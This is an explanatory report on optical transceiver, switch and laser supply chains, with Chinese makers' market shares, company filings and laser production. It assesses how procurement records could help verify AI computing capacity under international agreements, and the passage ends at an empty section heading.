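# Chinese optical transceiver and switch makers and the monitoring of AI computing in China and the West

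## What transceivers and switches can reveal about an AI cluster

Optical transceivers and network switches connect the chips in an AI data center so that they can work as one machine. A transceiver, or module, is a pluggable device that turns electrical signals into light for a glass fibre and turns arriving light back into electrical signals. A switch receives data at one port, reads its destination and sends it out through another. A large cluster needs many of both, so purchase records show roughly who is building computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that Chinese vendors ship nearly two-thirds of the world's transceivers. China is also working to replace the foreign parts in these transceivers.

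### Why a cluster needs so much network

An accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a model of that size exceeds both the memory and the computing throughput of any single chip. Developers therefore split the job over thousands of accelerators, which need a network to connect them.

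How the work is split among chips determines how much data must move between them. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, work on different examples, and average their corrections before the next step. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a single layer, so the chips must swap partial results many times in each step. Expert parallelism places specialised sub-networks on different chips and sends each piece of text to the ones it needs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic between servers from data parallelism as modest, while tensor and expert parallelism require frequent, fine-grained exchanges with very little delay.

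In all of these schemes, chips wait for one another, so a fault in one place can idle hardware everywhere else. Cisco's Bill Gartner says in Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics* that a single unstable link can undermine the use of GPUs across a whole training cluster. A builder therefore cannot save much money by buying too little networking equipment.

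### Where copper stops

The scale-up network connects closely coupled accelerators over short, very fast links, and the scale-out network connects racks and rows. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator* gives a range of millimetres to several metres for scale-up links and 1 m to 2 km for scale-out links.

Copper links are cheaper than optical ones wherever they work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that an optical module draws about a hundred times the power of a one-metre passive copper cable. But copper blurs a fast signal until each symbol runs into the next, and strengthening the signal does not help. The usable length therefore shrinks as the data rate rises. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives passive copper cable a reach of about 1 m at 224 gigabits per second and a projected reach of tens of centimetres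 at 448.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system packs 72 GPUs into one rack and connects them with 5,184 copper cables. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, quote chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that optics would have used 20 kilowatts per rack for those connections alone. Patel and Nishball disagree with some investors' conclusion that clusters would now need fewer transceivers. Each of the 72 GPUs still has its own port to the scale-out network, as in the previous generation, and those ports stay empty only if the customer buys just one rack.

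Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips in one scale-up network. The network spans 16 racks, too far for copper, so Huawei had to use optics even for the scale-up links, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Ascend chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them, and the extra optics increase power consumption.

Switches connect the links in a cluster's network. The industry rates switch chips by total throughput, so a chip rated at 51.2 terabits per second can serve 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each. When a cluster outgrows the ports of one switch, the builder adds a second tier of switches above the first, then a third. Every port that leads to a fibre takes a transceiver module, so switch orders and module orders offer a partial check on each other.

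### One bit's way through a module

A bit leaves the switch chip as an electrical signal and crosses the circuit board to the front panel, where the module plugs in. NVIDIA gives the length of that path as 14 to 16 inches (about 35 to 40 cm), which is enough to corrupt a fast signal. The module therefore first passes the signal through a digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that cleans it up and re-times it.

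The restored signal then drives a modulator, which varies the brightness of a laser's light. The light carries the bit down the fibre to a second module, where a photodetector turns the light into a faint electrical current and a transimpedance amplifier boosts it. The second module's DSP cleans up the signal again, and the bit passes through the connector into the next switch or server. Each module sends and receives at the same time. A small microcontroller sets the laser and manages the DSP.

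In NVIDIA's example, a module for 1.6 terabits per second uses around 30 watts, more than half of it in the DSP. Linear-drive modules (LPO) have no DSP and rely on the switch or server chip to correct the signal. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses LPO modules, so a count of Chinese clusters based on imported DSPs would miss such a system.

Module makers have two main ways to produce the modulated light. One uses an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a steady laser and a modulator on one chip. The modulator absorbs more or less of the light as the voltage changes. The chip is made of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light well at the wavelengths that suit the fibre. Each data lane needs its own EML, so an eight-lane module needs eight.

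Silicon photonics moves most of these functions onto a silicon chip, which holds the modulators, light guides and photodetectors. Silicon emits light poorly (it tends to release energy as heat), so a separate continuous-wave (CW) laser, still made of indium phosphide, supplies a steady beam. The chip divides that beam among several lanes and modulates each one. ChinaTalk notes that such a module needs only a few lasers, while the older design has one per lane. A count of lasers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which design they went into.

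Short links can also use VCSELs, small lasers that emit from the surface of the chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives their limit as around 150 m at 100 gigabits per second, compared with several kilometres for silicon photonics. Using data from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, the *Industry Overview* in a draft Hong Kong listing document puts 2025 sales of data-center optical links at $6.5 billion for silicon photonics, $5.0 billion for EML products and $4.7 billion for VCSEL products.

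### Speed classes

Modules are named for their total data rate, so an 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second and a 1.6T module carries 1.6 terabits. The total is the number of lanes times the speed of each lane. Today's 800G modules mostly use eight lanes at 100 gigabits per second, and Applied Optoelectronics' *Planning Through Overlapping Generations* describes the step to 1.6T as a doubling of the lane speed to 200. In March 2026 the Chinese maker Eoptolink demonstrated a 1.6T module that carries 400 gigabits per second on each wavelength, so it needs only four lanes, and a 3.2T module would need eight (Eoptolink 2026).

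The market is moving quickly to faster classes of module. TrendForce's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* (2026) estimates that modules of 800G and above made up 19.5% of world shipments in 2024 and will exceed 60% by 2026. In the *Industry Overview*, Frost & Sullivan forecasts that 1.6T sales will rise from $0.8 billion in 2025 to $5.5 billion in 2026. The class of module in an order is therefore a clue to a project's date and purpose. A large purchase of 1.6T modules in 2026, for example, is much more likely to be for a new AI cluster than for a telephone company's upgrade. Counting modules without separating them by class would be misleading, because one 1.6T module carries as much traffic as four 400G ones.

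### Orders as evidence

Procurement monitoring means inferring what a program is building from the equipment and parts it buys. It might be used to check compliance with proposed international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that a state uses its declared computing as it claims from checking that nobody has hidden AI data centers. The verifier is the state or body that does the checking, and the inspected party is the state or company being checked. An undeclared cluster is a computing facility that the inspected party has not reported, although an agreement requires it to.

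Procurement records are mostly useful for finding undeclared clusters, which don't appear on inspectors' lists and have to be detected from other traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes unusual patterns in energy consumption, hardware imports and financial transactions among the traces that a state could detect without the other side's consent, but notes that a concerted effort at concealment limits the method.

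Modules and switches are candidates for such a trace because builders buy them roughly in proportion to accelerators. The ratio varies by design but is commonly a few modules per accelerator. Huang put it at six per GPU in a March 2025 speech, according to *Nvidia reveals plan to scale AI 'factories' with co-packaged optics* (2025). A network can reach six if each GPU has one port and there are three tiers of switches with the same total bandwidth at every tier. Each GPU then accounts for three links, with a module at both ends of each link. A two-tier network needs four modules per GPU, or two if the first hop uses copper.

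Huawei's system is far outside that range. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 modules of the 400G class for its 384 chips, or 18 per chip. (Their subtitle says 14, which may cover only the scale-up network.) An order for 90,000 modules would therefore be enough for about 15,000 GPUs at Huang's ratio, but only about 5,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's design. To estimate a cluster's size from the number of modules, a monitor needs to know, or guess well, what kind of system they are for.

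Spending is another way to measure the same proportion. The research firm LightCounting, in Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*, puts optics at 2.7% of the capital spending of the top five cloud companies in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. The share is steady enough to be useful, but an analyst who estimated total 2026 spending from that year's optics sales using the 2025 share would overstate it by about 15%.

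A supplier might also see an order for transceiver modules before the cluster does any work, whereas a satellite looking for heat or power use would have to wait until the cluster is running. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes the network as perhaps the hardest part of a new training cluster to get running, with hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables to connect, and cites xAI's Colossus, which reached full capacity in four months. A builder working that fast needs the modules on site early. An order is weaker evidence of a new cluster if the buyer might be stockpiling, which a company that fears a trade ban has good reason to do.

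Co-packaged optics could further weaken module orders as a sign of AI computing, because they put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip and leave no separate module to order. The loss is small for now. The *Industry Overview* attributes $16.1 billion of the $16.2 billion in 2025 sales to pluggable modules, but it forecasts that co-packaged optics will account for $28.6 billion of $88.7 billion in 2030. A monitor would have to track lasers and switches instead, and Nvidia says its own co-packaged design uses a quarter as many lasers.

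### What "Chinese supply" means

A transceiver can be called Chinese because a Chinese firm sells it, because the firm assembles it in China, or because its parts come from China, and a single module may meet only some of these tests. Innolight of China is the world's largest transceiver vendor, but Tom's Hardware reports that Innolight and Eoptolink build their modules around DSPs from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, with laser components from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. The American laser makers in turn need Chinese indium phosphide.

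Regulators have not settled on one meaning either. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new authorization for import or sale. ChinaTalk explains that a July 2026 rule on components applies only to parts from companies named on that list, while the FCC's earlier entries for drones and routers depend on whether a product is made outside the United States or its content is not mostly domestic. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that the definition of a Chinese company in a draft rule on transceivers is still unknown.

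Each meaning points to a different set of records for monitoring. The seller's nationality largely determines which government can demand its order book. The place of assembly determines whether a module crosses a border on its way to the customer and leaves a customs entry; a module assembled in Suzhou for a data center in Inner Mongolia leaves none. The origin of the parts determines whether a foreign chip or laser company has a record of selling them, even if the module never leaves China.

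That last kind of record is the main way for an outsider to measure what China is building, but it is hard to interpret because Chinese module makers also sell abroad. Innolight earns 90% of its revenue outside China, according to a Foundation for American Innovation report that Reuters cites in Business Standard's *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. A signal processor that Broadcom sells to a Chinese module maker may well end up in Virginia. These records also become less useful as Chinese suppliers learn to make more of the foreign parts themselves.

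The same export figure also gives China some indication of how much AI computing capacity the West is building. ChinaTalk argues that a transceiver could not read the data passing through it or send that data anywhere, but a supplier still knows how many modules a customer has ordered, in which speed class and for what delivery date.

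## Market counts and company filings: how much of world supply is Chinese

Chinese companies supply between 55% and 75% of the world's optical transceivers, depending on which modules a research firm counts and whether it measures revenue, units or factory capacity. The share is highest in the fastest modules, which large AI clusters need. But the two biggest Chinese makers earn over 90% of their revenue abroad, so a high share of world supply is weak evidence about computing inside China. Chinese data centers buy mostly from other firms, and there is less public information about them.

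### What each estimate measures

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates each company's share of data-center transceiver revenue in 2025. Innolight was first with about 27%, the American company Coherent second with about 17%, and Eoptolink third. Chinese makers together had about 60% of revenue and nearly two-thirds of units, which implies that their average module brought in about a quarter less than the average module from other makers. Lower prices or a larger proportion of slow or short-range modules could explain the gap.

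TrendForce puts Chinese makers' share of world contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 at 56%, according to I-Connect007. This figure measures capacity, so it is not directly comparable with Counterpoint's shares of sales. TrendForce attributes 46% of world capacity to Chinese makers that export mainly to North America, such as Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group (CIG), which leaves about 10% for all other Chinese makers. TrendForce counts capacity by the maker's nationality, so the estimate presumably includes these companies' production lines in Thailand.

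Frost & Sullivan's ranking in the *Industry Overview* covers every transceiver that makers sold to outside customers in 2025, including those for telephone networks. The document replaces competitors' names with letters, but most are easy to recover because it gives each company's founding year and stock exchange, and the two largest revenues closely match published accounts. The table includes the names that fit.

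| Maker | All speeds (billion yuan) | 400G and above | 800G and above | 800G and above, as share of the maker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | 37.5 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 68% |
| Eoptolink | 24.8 | 20.3 | 13.6 | 55% |
| Coherent (US) | 20.5 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 25% |
| Accelink | 10.5 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 35% |
| Hisense Broadband | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 35% |
| Huagong (parent of HG Genuine) | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 7% |
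| Chinese subsidiary founded in 2001 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 35% |
| Lumentum (US) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 24% |
| CIG | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 24% |
| World | 161.8 | 112.9 | 65.3 | 40% |

The eight Chinese companies in the ranking (the seven in the table and the smaller one that commissioned the study) have 57.5% of all transceiver revenue, at least 62% in modules of 400G and above, and 73% in modules of 800G and above. These are minimum figures for China, because the "others" in each column must include some smaller Chinese makers.

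Estimates of Innolight's 2025 share range from 21% to 39% because they cover different markets. Frost & Sullivan gives it 23% of all transceivers and 39% of those at 800G and above. Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing* reports 21% of the world market and 28% of high-speed data-center modules. The 21% probably refers to a broader market than transceivers. Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites a LightCounting estimate of $24.8 billion for all optical interconnects in 2025. Innolight's revenue that year was about $5.4 billion (at 7.1 yuan to the dollar), or 22% of that total.

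Second place is less clear, because Counterpoint ranks Coherent ahead of Eoptolink and Frost & Sullivan ranks Eoptolink ahead. Eoptolink's total revenue was about 65% of Innolight's. Applying that ratio to Innolight's market share in Counterpoint's count would give Eoptolink roughly 17.5%, practically level with Coherent.

The research firm Cignal AI (2026) counts almost 20 million data-center modules of 400G or faster shipped in the first quarter of 2026, up 145% from a year earlier. More than half were 800G modules. The firm expects shipments of 1.6T modules to exceed 10 million in 2026, and it ranks Innolight first in both units and revenue "by a wide margin". If Counterpoint's two-thirds share also holds for these faster modules, Chinese makers shipped about 13 million of the 20 million.

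### How Chinese makers overtook the American ones

American companies led this market in the 2010s. The largest of them, Finisar, is now part of Coherent. Innolight's parent company began in 1987 making washing machine motors and later acquired Innolight, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026).

Frost & Sullivan's growth rates suggest that Coherent lost the lead only recently. Its transceiver revenue grew by 22.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, so its 20.5 billion yuan in 2025 implies about 13.7 billion in 2023 (20.5 ÷ 1.222²). The same calculation gives about 10.2 billion yuan for Innolight and 3.0 billion for Eoptolink. However, Zhongji InnoLight cites a different consultancy, CIC, which ranks it first in every year since 2021. CIC measures revenue from "optical interconnects solutions", and defining the category differently might be enough to change the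 order.

Of the American makers, Coherent grew steadily and Lumentum slowly, but the leading Chinese makers took most of the new business. Sales of modules at 800G and above rose from 12.8 billion yuan in 2023 to 65.3 billion in 2025, according to the *Industry Overview*. The growth rates it reports imply that Innolight and Eoptolink captured about two-thirds of the increase.

Part of the reason may be how cloud companies choose suppliers. They certify the supplier first and then each product, and a new supplier typically needs several years of tests and pilot use before it receives large orders. A maker that qualifies early in a new speed class can therefore keep much of that business until the next class arrives. Counterpoint Research also credits Innolight's manufacturing, specifically its ability to align optical parts to within nanometres, remove heat and keep defects low at very large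 volumes. It thinks Coherent and Lumentum could not take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months.

### Innolight and Eoptolink

Innolight's revenue in 2025 was 38.24 billion yuan, 90.58% of it from abroad, according to Quartr's *Zhongji Innolight Co. (300308) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. The company reports revenue of 41.78 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, with 94.8% from outside mainland China. Foreign sales tripled in a year, while sales in mainland China grew by 7.7% to 2.16 billion yuan.

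The customers' budgets explain much of this imbalance. The same filing puts combined capital spending at $164.9 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google in the second quarter of 2026, and at 64.7 billion yuan (a little over $9 billion) for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the first quarter.

Another reason, according to Counterpoint Research, is that US export controls on AI chips limit Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters that need only 100G and 400G modules. That claim is too general, since Innolight reports growing deliveries of both 400G and 800G modules to these companies. But it fits Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses 400G-class modules.

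Innolight's five largest customers accounted for 76.0% of its revenue in 2025 and 81.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Zhongji Xuchuang (03308) will sell 54.5 million shares globally* (2026), which summarizes the prospectus for the company's July 2026 Hong Kong listing. The largest customer alone accounted for 24.1% and 25.1% in those periods. Mainland China accounted for only 9.4% of revenue in 2025, much less than the largest customer did, so that customer's purchases must have been mostly outside mainland China.

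Innolight has factories in Suzhou, Tongling, Chengdu, Taiwan and Thailand, and says the Chengdu factory supports its domestic sales. According to Counterpoint, Innolight and Eoptolink often do final assembly and testing for American orders in Southeast Asia. Many of the modules that Chinese firms sell to American data centers therefore never appear in Chinese export statistics as finished modules.

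Zhongji InnoLight still depends on foreign chips. Optical and electrical chips usually make up more than half of the material cost of a fast module, and the company says the suppliers of chips for speeds of 200G and above are mainly overseas. Two of these suppliers, Coherent and Lumentum, also compete with InnoLight in finished modules. InnoLight says it can build modules with either EMLs or silicon photonics to reduce the risk of shortages. This flexibility also makes it harder to estimate its module output from its laser purchases.

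Eoptolink has an even smaller domestic business. Quartr's *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives revenue of 24.84 billion yuan, up 187% in a year, with 96.16% from abroad, so sales in China were less than 1 billion yuan. Eoptolink also started up the second phase of its Thai plant during the year.

### Who supplies Chinese buyers

The *Industry Overview* puts China's own transceiver market at 42.9 billion yuan in 2025, a figure that covers all speeds and includes telephone networks. (The text gives China 25.6% of the world market, but the chart's figures imply 26.5%.) Innolight's domestic sales were about 3.6 billion yuan that year and Eoptolink's about 0.95 billion. These two world leaders therefore supplied only about a tenth of the Chinese market by value, although they supplied about half of the market elsewhere.

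Most of the rest came from the next tier. Among the specialized makers, Wuhan-based Accelink sold the most transceivers inside China in 2024, followed by HG Genuine, Hisense Broadband and Innolight. The first three sell slower products on average than the two leaders. Modules of 800G and above bring in about a third of transceiver revenue at Accelink and Hisense Broadband and 7% at Huagong, compared with 68% at Innolight. One would expect this of suppliers that sell to many telephone companies and Chinese cloud companies, but the ranking does not separate their sales by country.

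Some of these makers also want foreign business. Laserfair's *Revenue Hits 14.355 Billion Yuan! Huagong Technology Posts Another Record Performance* reports that Huagong's high-speed module plant in Thailand is now operating. TrendForce already classifies CIG as an exporter to North America.

Even the companies on this longer list could not have supplied all the transceivers China bought. The six smaller companies in the ranking sold 30.8 billion yuan of transceivers worldwide. If they had sold all of them in China, they and the two leaders would have supplied about 35.4 billion yuan of the 42.9 billion yuan Chinese market. At least 7.5 billion yuan, or 17% of the market, must have come from foreign vendors or from Chinese makers too small or too private to appear by letter in the ranking.

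The Chinese buyers Alibaba and Tencent also bought shares in the exporter Innolight. They were cornerstone investors in its Hong Kong offering, meaning they committed to buy before the public sale. Yicai Global takes this as a sign of how important they consider the supply of optical parts. Their shares do not guarantee them modules in a shortage, but if Innolight lost access to American customers and could still obtain the foreign chips, it could redirect some of its very large export capacity to them.

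### What a monitor can learn from filings

The regional split of sales is the most useful figure for someone watching Chinese computing. It gives a ceiling on a listed maker's direct sales to customers in mainland China, and dividing those sales by an average module price gives a very rough number of modules. For the first quarter of 2026, Cignal AI puts revenue from data-center optical components at $7.7 billion and the number of high-speed modules at almost 20 million. That revenue also covers slower modules and other components, so the average high-speed module cost at most about $400.

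Innolight's mainland revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $320 million (at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), which would buy 800,000 modules at $400 each. That would supply about 130,000 accelerators at six modules each, or 44,000 in Huawei's CloudMatrix design, which needs 18 per accelerator. The actual number of modules could be higher, since slower modules cost less, or lower, since the revenue includes products such as automotive optics. An outsider cannot tell from the filing which network design the customers were building.

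A hidden cluster could also go unnoticed in such totals because the market is so large. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, at six modules each, would need about 60,000 modules. That is 0.3% of one quarter's world shipments and less than a tenth of the volume estimated above for Innolight's mainland sales, so ordinary growth would conceal it. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's design would need 1.8 million modules, more than twice Innolight's estimated mainland volume. If one or two listed makers filled an order of this size within a few months, their domestic revenue should jump visibly, but a buyer could avoid this by spreading the order over several suppliers and a longer period.

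Spending on parts can give an earlier signal than sales. Zhongji InnoLight builds modules to order, so it has to buy chips before it records the revenue. In the first half of 2026 its profit more than tripled to 14.7 billion yuan, but cash from operations fell from 3.2 billion to 1.8 billion. The company attributes the fall mainly to higher payments for raw materials and other goods. It also says it has reserved suppliers' capacity ahead of need. About 10% of the money from its Hong Kong listing will go to working capital and general purposes, including advance payments for critical components.

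An outsider can't easily tell whether Innolight is buying parts for orders it already holds or building up stocks in case of shortages or new restrictions. Growth in unpaid customer bills could also explain part of the low cash figure. Most of the parts are probably for modules that Innolight will sell abroad, so the same figures from Accelink or HG Genuine would be better evidence about Chinese clusters.

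Filings also show how much capacity a company plans to add. According to Zhitongcaijing, Innolight intends to spend about 30% of the listing proceeds on factories and expects them to add capacity for as many as 50 million modules a year within three years. That is a large expansion for one company, since the world's shipments of high-speed modules in the first quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about 80 million a year. The location of the factories matters for monitoring, because growth in Thailand would suggest that Innolight expects more American orders, while growth in Chengdu might point to more demand within China.

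All of this data is published late. Innolight published its regional sales for January to June 2026 on August 21, by which time a module delivered in early January could have been running in a cluster for more than half a year. Filings are therefore more useful for checking an earlier estimate of a country's computing than for detecting a cluster under construction.

### What filings leave out

Zhitongcaijing's account of Innolight's prospectus gives the largest customers' shares of revenue but not their names. The interim report describes buyers in general terms, as cloud service providers and suppliers of AI computing systems. A system supplier may install the modules in equipment for somebody else, and Innolight makes some of its sales through agents. In either case, Innolight might not know which data center will use its modules, so even full access to its order book would leave some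 destinations unknown.

The regional figures have a related weakness, because Zhongji InnoLight combines the United States, Europe, Southeast Asia and all other foreign markets in one category. If it records sales by place of delivery, modules for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would count as foreign revenue. The mainland figure would then understate the computing that Chinese companies control, though it would still be a fair guide to InnoLight's sales into China.

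A module business can be hard to see in the accounts of a larger group. Huagong also makes sensors for cars, and Hisense Broadband belongs to a group better known for household appliances, so a change in the parent's total revenue may have nothing to do with transceivers. Huawei is a much bigger gap in the data because it isn't listed on any stock exchange, and Frost & Sullivan's ranking excludes modules that a company makes for its own equipment. Cignal AI covers Huawei and ZTE, but an outsider cannot check an estimate for Huawei against a half-yearly filing like Innolight's.

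China Securities Regulatory Commission provisions that took effect in July 2025 require listed companies to keep state secrets out of their disclosures and allow them to postpone or omit commercial secrets, which can include information about customers and suppliers. In periodic reports, companies can replace a name with a code or give only a combined figure. A military research institute and an ordinary cloud company that wanted privacy could therefore look the same in a supplier's accounts. The supplier's total revenue should still include sales to a secret customer, so the rules hide the buyer's identity better than they hide the sale.

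A monitor could try to work around the missing names by adding up every listed maker's mainland sales and comparing the total with the needs of declared data centers. The unexplained 7.5 billion yuan in the 2025 market shows how imprecise the result would be. At $400 a module, that would buy about 2.6 million modules, enough for nearly 150,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's design. Much of the money probably went to telephone equipment and to foreign or smaller Chinese suppliers with nothing to hide. But a monitor could not rule out from market totals that some of it paid for a large undeclared cluster, and the sum excludes any modules that Huawei makes for its own systems.

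## Prospectuses and product records: China's progress on lasers

American and Japanese companies still sell most of the lasers that go into fast modules. Chinese makers have made the most progress with the CW lasers used in silicon photonics, and one of them shipped more than ten million in 2025. They are much further behind in EMLs, with at most about 5% of the open market for the fast types that year. A Chinese module maker can therefore stop buying foreign lasers by moving to silicon photonics. Foreign laser makers' sales to China would then be a much less reliable guide to how many modules China is building.

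The most detailed evidence comes from Yuanjie Semiconductor Technology, a laser maker in Shaanxi province. Its shares trade in Shanghai, and in March 2026 it applied to list in Hong Kong as well. Yuanjie calls itself the world's sixth-largest seller of laser chips and the second-largest for silicon photonics, based on a market study it commissioned from the consultancy CIC.

### Making a laser chip

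A laser chip starts as a polished wafer of indium phosphide. The maker heats the wafer in a reactor and passes gases containing indium, phosphorus and other elements over it. These elements settle on the surface as new layers of crystal, a process called metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD). The light comes from layers a few nanometres thick, called quantum wells. Their thickness and composition determine which wavelengths the chip can amplify, so a small error in either can ruin the chip.

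The maker then etches a grating, a row of ridges that reflects one wavelength back through the chip and suppresses the others. The spacing of the ridges is the wavelength divided by twice the refractive index of the crystal. For light of 1,310 nanometres and an index of about 3.2, that is roughly 205 nanometres. An error of 1% in the spacing would shift the laser's wavelength by about 13 nanometres. Yuanjie draws the pattern with an electron beam because a small deliberate shift in the pattern gives a purer single wavelength, and the older holographic method can only produce evenly spaced ridges. The wafer then goes back into the reactor, where more crystal grows over the grating.

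After that, the maker forms a channel to guide the light, thins the wafer, adds electrodes and splits the wafer into bars. The maker then coats one end of each bar to reflect the light and the other end to let it out. According to Yuanjie, making a CW laser takes hundreds of steps. Small losses add up. If 200 steps each spoiled 0.5% of the chips, only 37% would survive (0.995²⁰⁰).

An EML is harder to make because it needs two devices on one chip. The laser section has to emit strongly at the working wavelength, while the modulator section has to let that light through until a voltage makes it absorb. Each section needs its own quantum wells, so the maker grows the layers for one section, etches part of them away and grows the other section's layers against the cut edge. Defects at this joint weaken the chip, and the exposed material can oxidize in air and fail early. The modulator must also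 change state about 50 billion times a second to carry 100 gigabits per second on one lane, so even a little stray capacitance slows it too much.

A company can announce a working laser chip long before it earns anything from it. Customers test samples, place a small trial order and move to large orders only after several successful production runs. Makers age their chips under heat and high current to show that they will last, and some customers also need proof that the chips survive humid air, because their modules aren't airtight. Whether customers have samples, have approved the part or are buying it in volume is therefore a much better guide to China's supply than the announcement.

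### Why CW lasers came first

A CW laser has no modulator, so its maker avoids both the difficult joint between laser and modulator and the need for very fast switching. The laser still has to be powerful, because some light is lost on its way into the silicon chip and several lanes share the rest. It also has to run at high current for years without wearing out.

Silicon photonics also halves the number of lasers in a module. A 400G module takes four 100G EMLs or two CW lasers, and a 1.6T module takes eight 200G EMLs or four CW lasers. A Chinese maker's share of laser revenue can therefore understate how much data its lasers carry. CIC expects silicon photonics to grow from 29% of data-center optical sales in 2024 to 64% in 2030, which would favour makers of CW lasers.

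*通信光互联行业* (Shi 2026), a Chinese broker's report on the optical industry, argues that the newest Chinese and foreign CW lasers are of the same generation, and that Chinese suppliers will reshape the world market. Yuanjie's sales support the first claim for lasers of 70 and 100 milliwatts, which it shipped in large volumes in 2025. The evidence is weaker for the more powerful lasers that co-packaged optics will need. Yuanjie has developed a 300-milliwatt laser but was still refining it in spring 2026. CIC expects lasers above 100 milliwatts to account for about two-thirds of CW sales by 2030.

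Foreign companies' priorities may also have helped. Lumentum, the largest seller of fast lasers, earned about 15 times as much from EMLs as from CW lasers in 2025, according to CIC's figures. With both types in short supply, such a company has good reason to use its factories for EMLs and leave some of the CW market to newcomers.

### What Yuanjie sells

Yuanjie's sales to data-center customers were negligible in 2023. Two years later they made up almost two-thirds of its revenue.

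| Yuanjie's laser chips | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center revenue (million yuan) | 4.6 | 48.0 | 393.3 |
| Data-center chips sold (million) | 0.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Average price (yuan) | 20.5 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Telecommunications revenue (million yuan) | 133.1 | 202.3 | 206.5 |
| Telecommunications chips sold (million) | 28.0 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| Average price (yuan) | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

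Nearly all of the 2025 data-center revenue came from CW lasers. If all 17.7 million chips were CW lasers, they could have supplied 4.4 million modules at 1.6T or 8.9 million at 400G. That is a substantial contribution, but Cignal AI's module count for the first quarter of 2026 alone is more than twice the higher figure.

Yuanjie measures its factory capacity in "standard units", which count a complicated chip as several simple ones. Capacity rose from 65.3 million units in 2024 to 115.3 million in 2025, when the factories produced 103.9 million units, or 90% of capacity. Yuanjie sold 53.4 million chips that year, of which 35.7 million were telecommunications lasers and 17.7 million were data-center lasers. If each telecommunications laser counts as one unit and stocks stayed level, each data-center laser used about 3.85 units of capacity ((103.9 − 35.7) ÷ 17.7). At that rate, Yuanjie could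 have made about 30 million data-center lasers a year if it had made nothing else.

Most of these lasers probably left China. One customer accounted for 320.8 million yuan of Yuanjie's 2025 revenue, equivalent to 82% of its data-center sales. Yuanjie doesn't name this customer, but it must be a very large maker of silicon photonics modules. Innolight is the most likely candidate, since it reportedly buys Yuanjie's 100-milliwatt laser. Innolight's own customers are mostly abroad, so a boom in Yuanjie's sales may reflect demand from American data centers more than from Chinese ones.

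Tang reports in *China's Yuanjie Jumps on USD637.5 Million Plan to Boost Laser Chip Capacity* that the company expects revenue of 900 to 950 million yuan for the first half of 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Tang attributes the increase to data-center construction in China, but the preceding paragraph gives a reason to doubt that explanation.

Outsiders cannot reliably convert the new revenue into a number of lasers. If telecommunications sales stayed at their 2025 level, data-center lasers brought in about 820 million yuan in those six months. At the 2025 price, that would be 37 million lasers, more than Yuanjie's factories could have made in all of 2025. The company has expanded since then, but higher prices or a shift to more expensive lasers must explain part of the increase. The rise in its gross margin, from 56% in 2025 to 78% in the first quarter of 2026, supports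 this.

Lasers are unlikely to limit a Chinese cluster that uses 400G modules. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's design would need 1.8 million modules, which would take 3.6 million CW lasers if every module used silicon photonics. Yuanjie sold about five times as many data-center lasers in 2025. The cluster's lasers would cost only about 80 million yuan ($11 million), so the purchase would be easy to miss in a company's accounts.

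Yuanjie plans to make many more lasers. In February 2026 it announced a new production center costing about 1.3 billion yuan, with construction planned to take 18 months. In August it announced a further 4.3 billion yuan for a laser production line and factories, which Tang says will take 24 months to build. The second plan exceeds Yuanjie's total assets at the end of 2025 (2.6 billion yuan), so it depends on new money or on profits staying high. Yuanjie has not disclosed what kinds of laser the new line will make or how many, so the plan is not evidence that it will supply more EMLs.

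### EMLs at 100 and 200 gigabits

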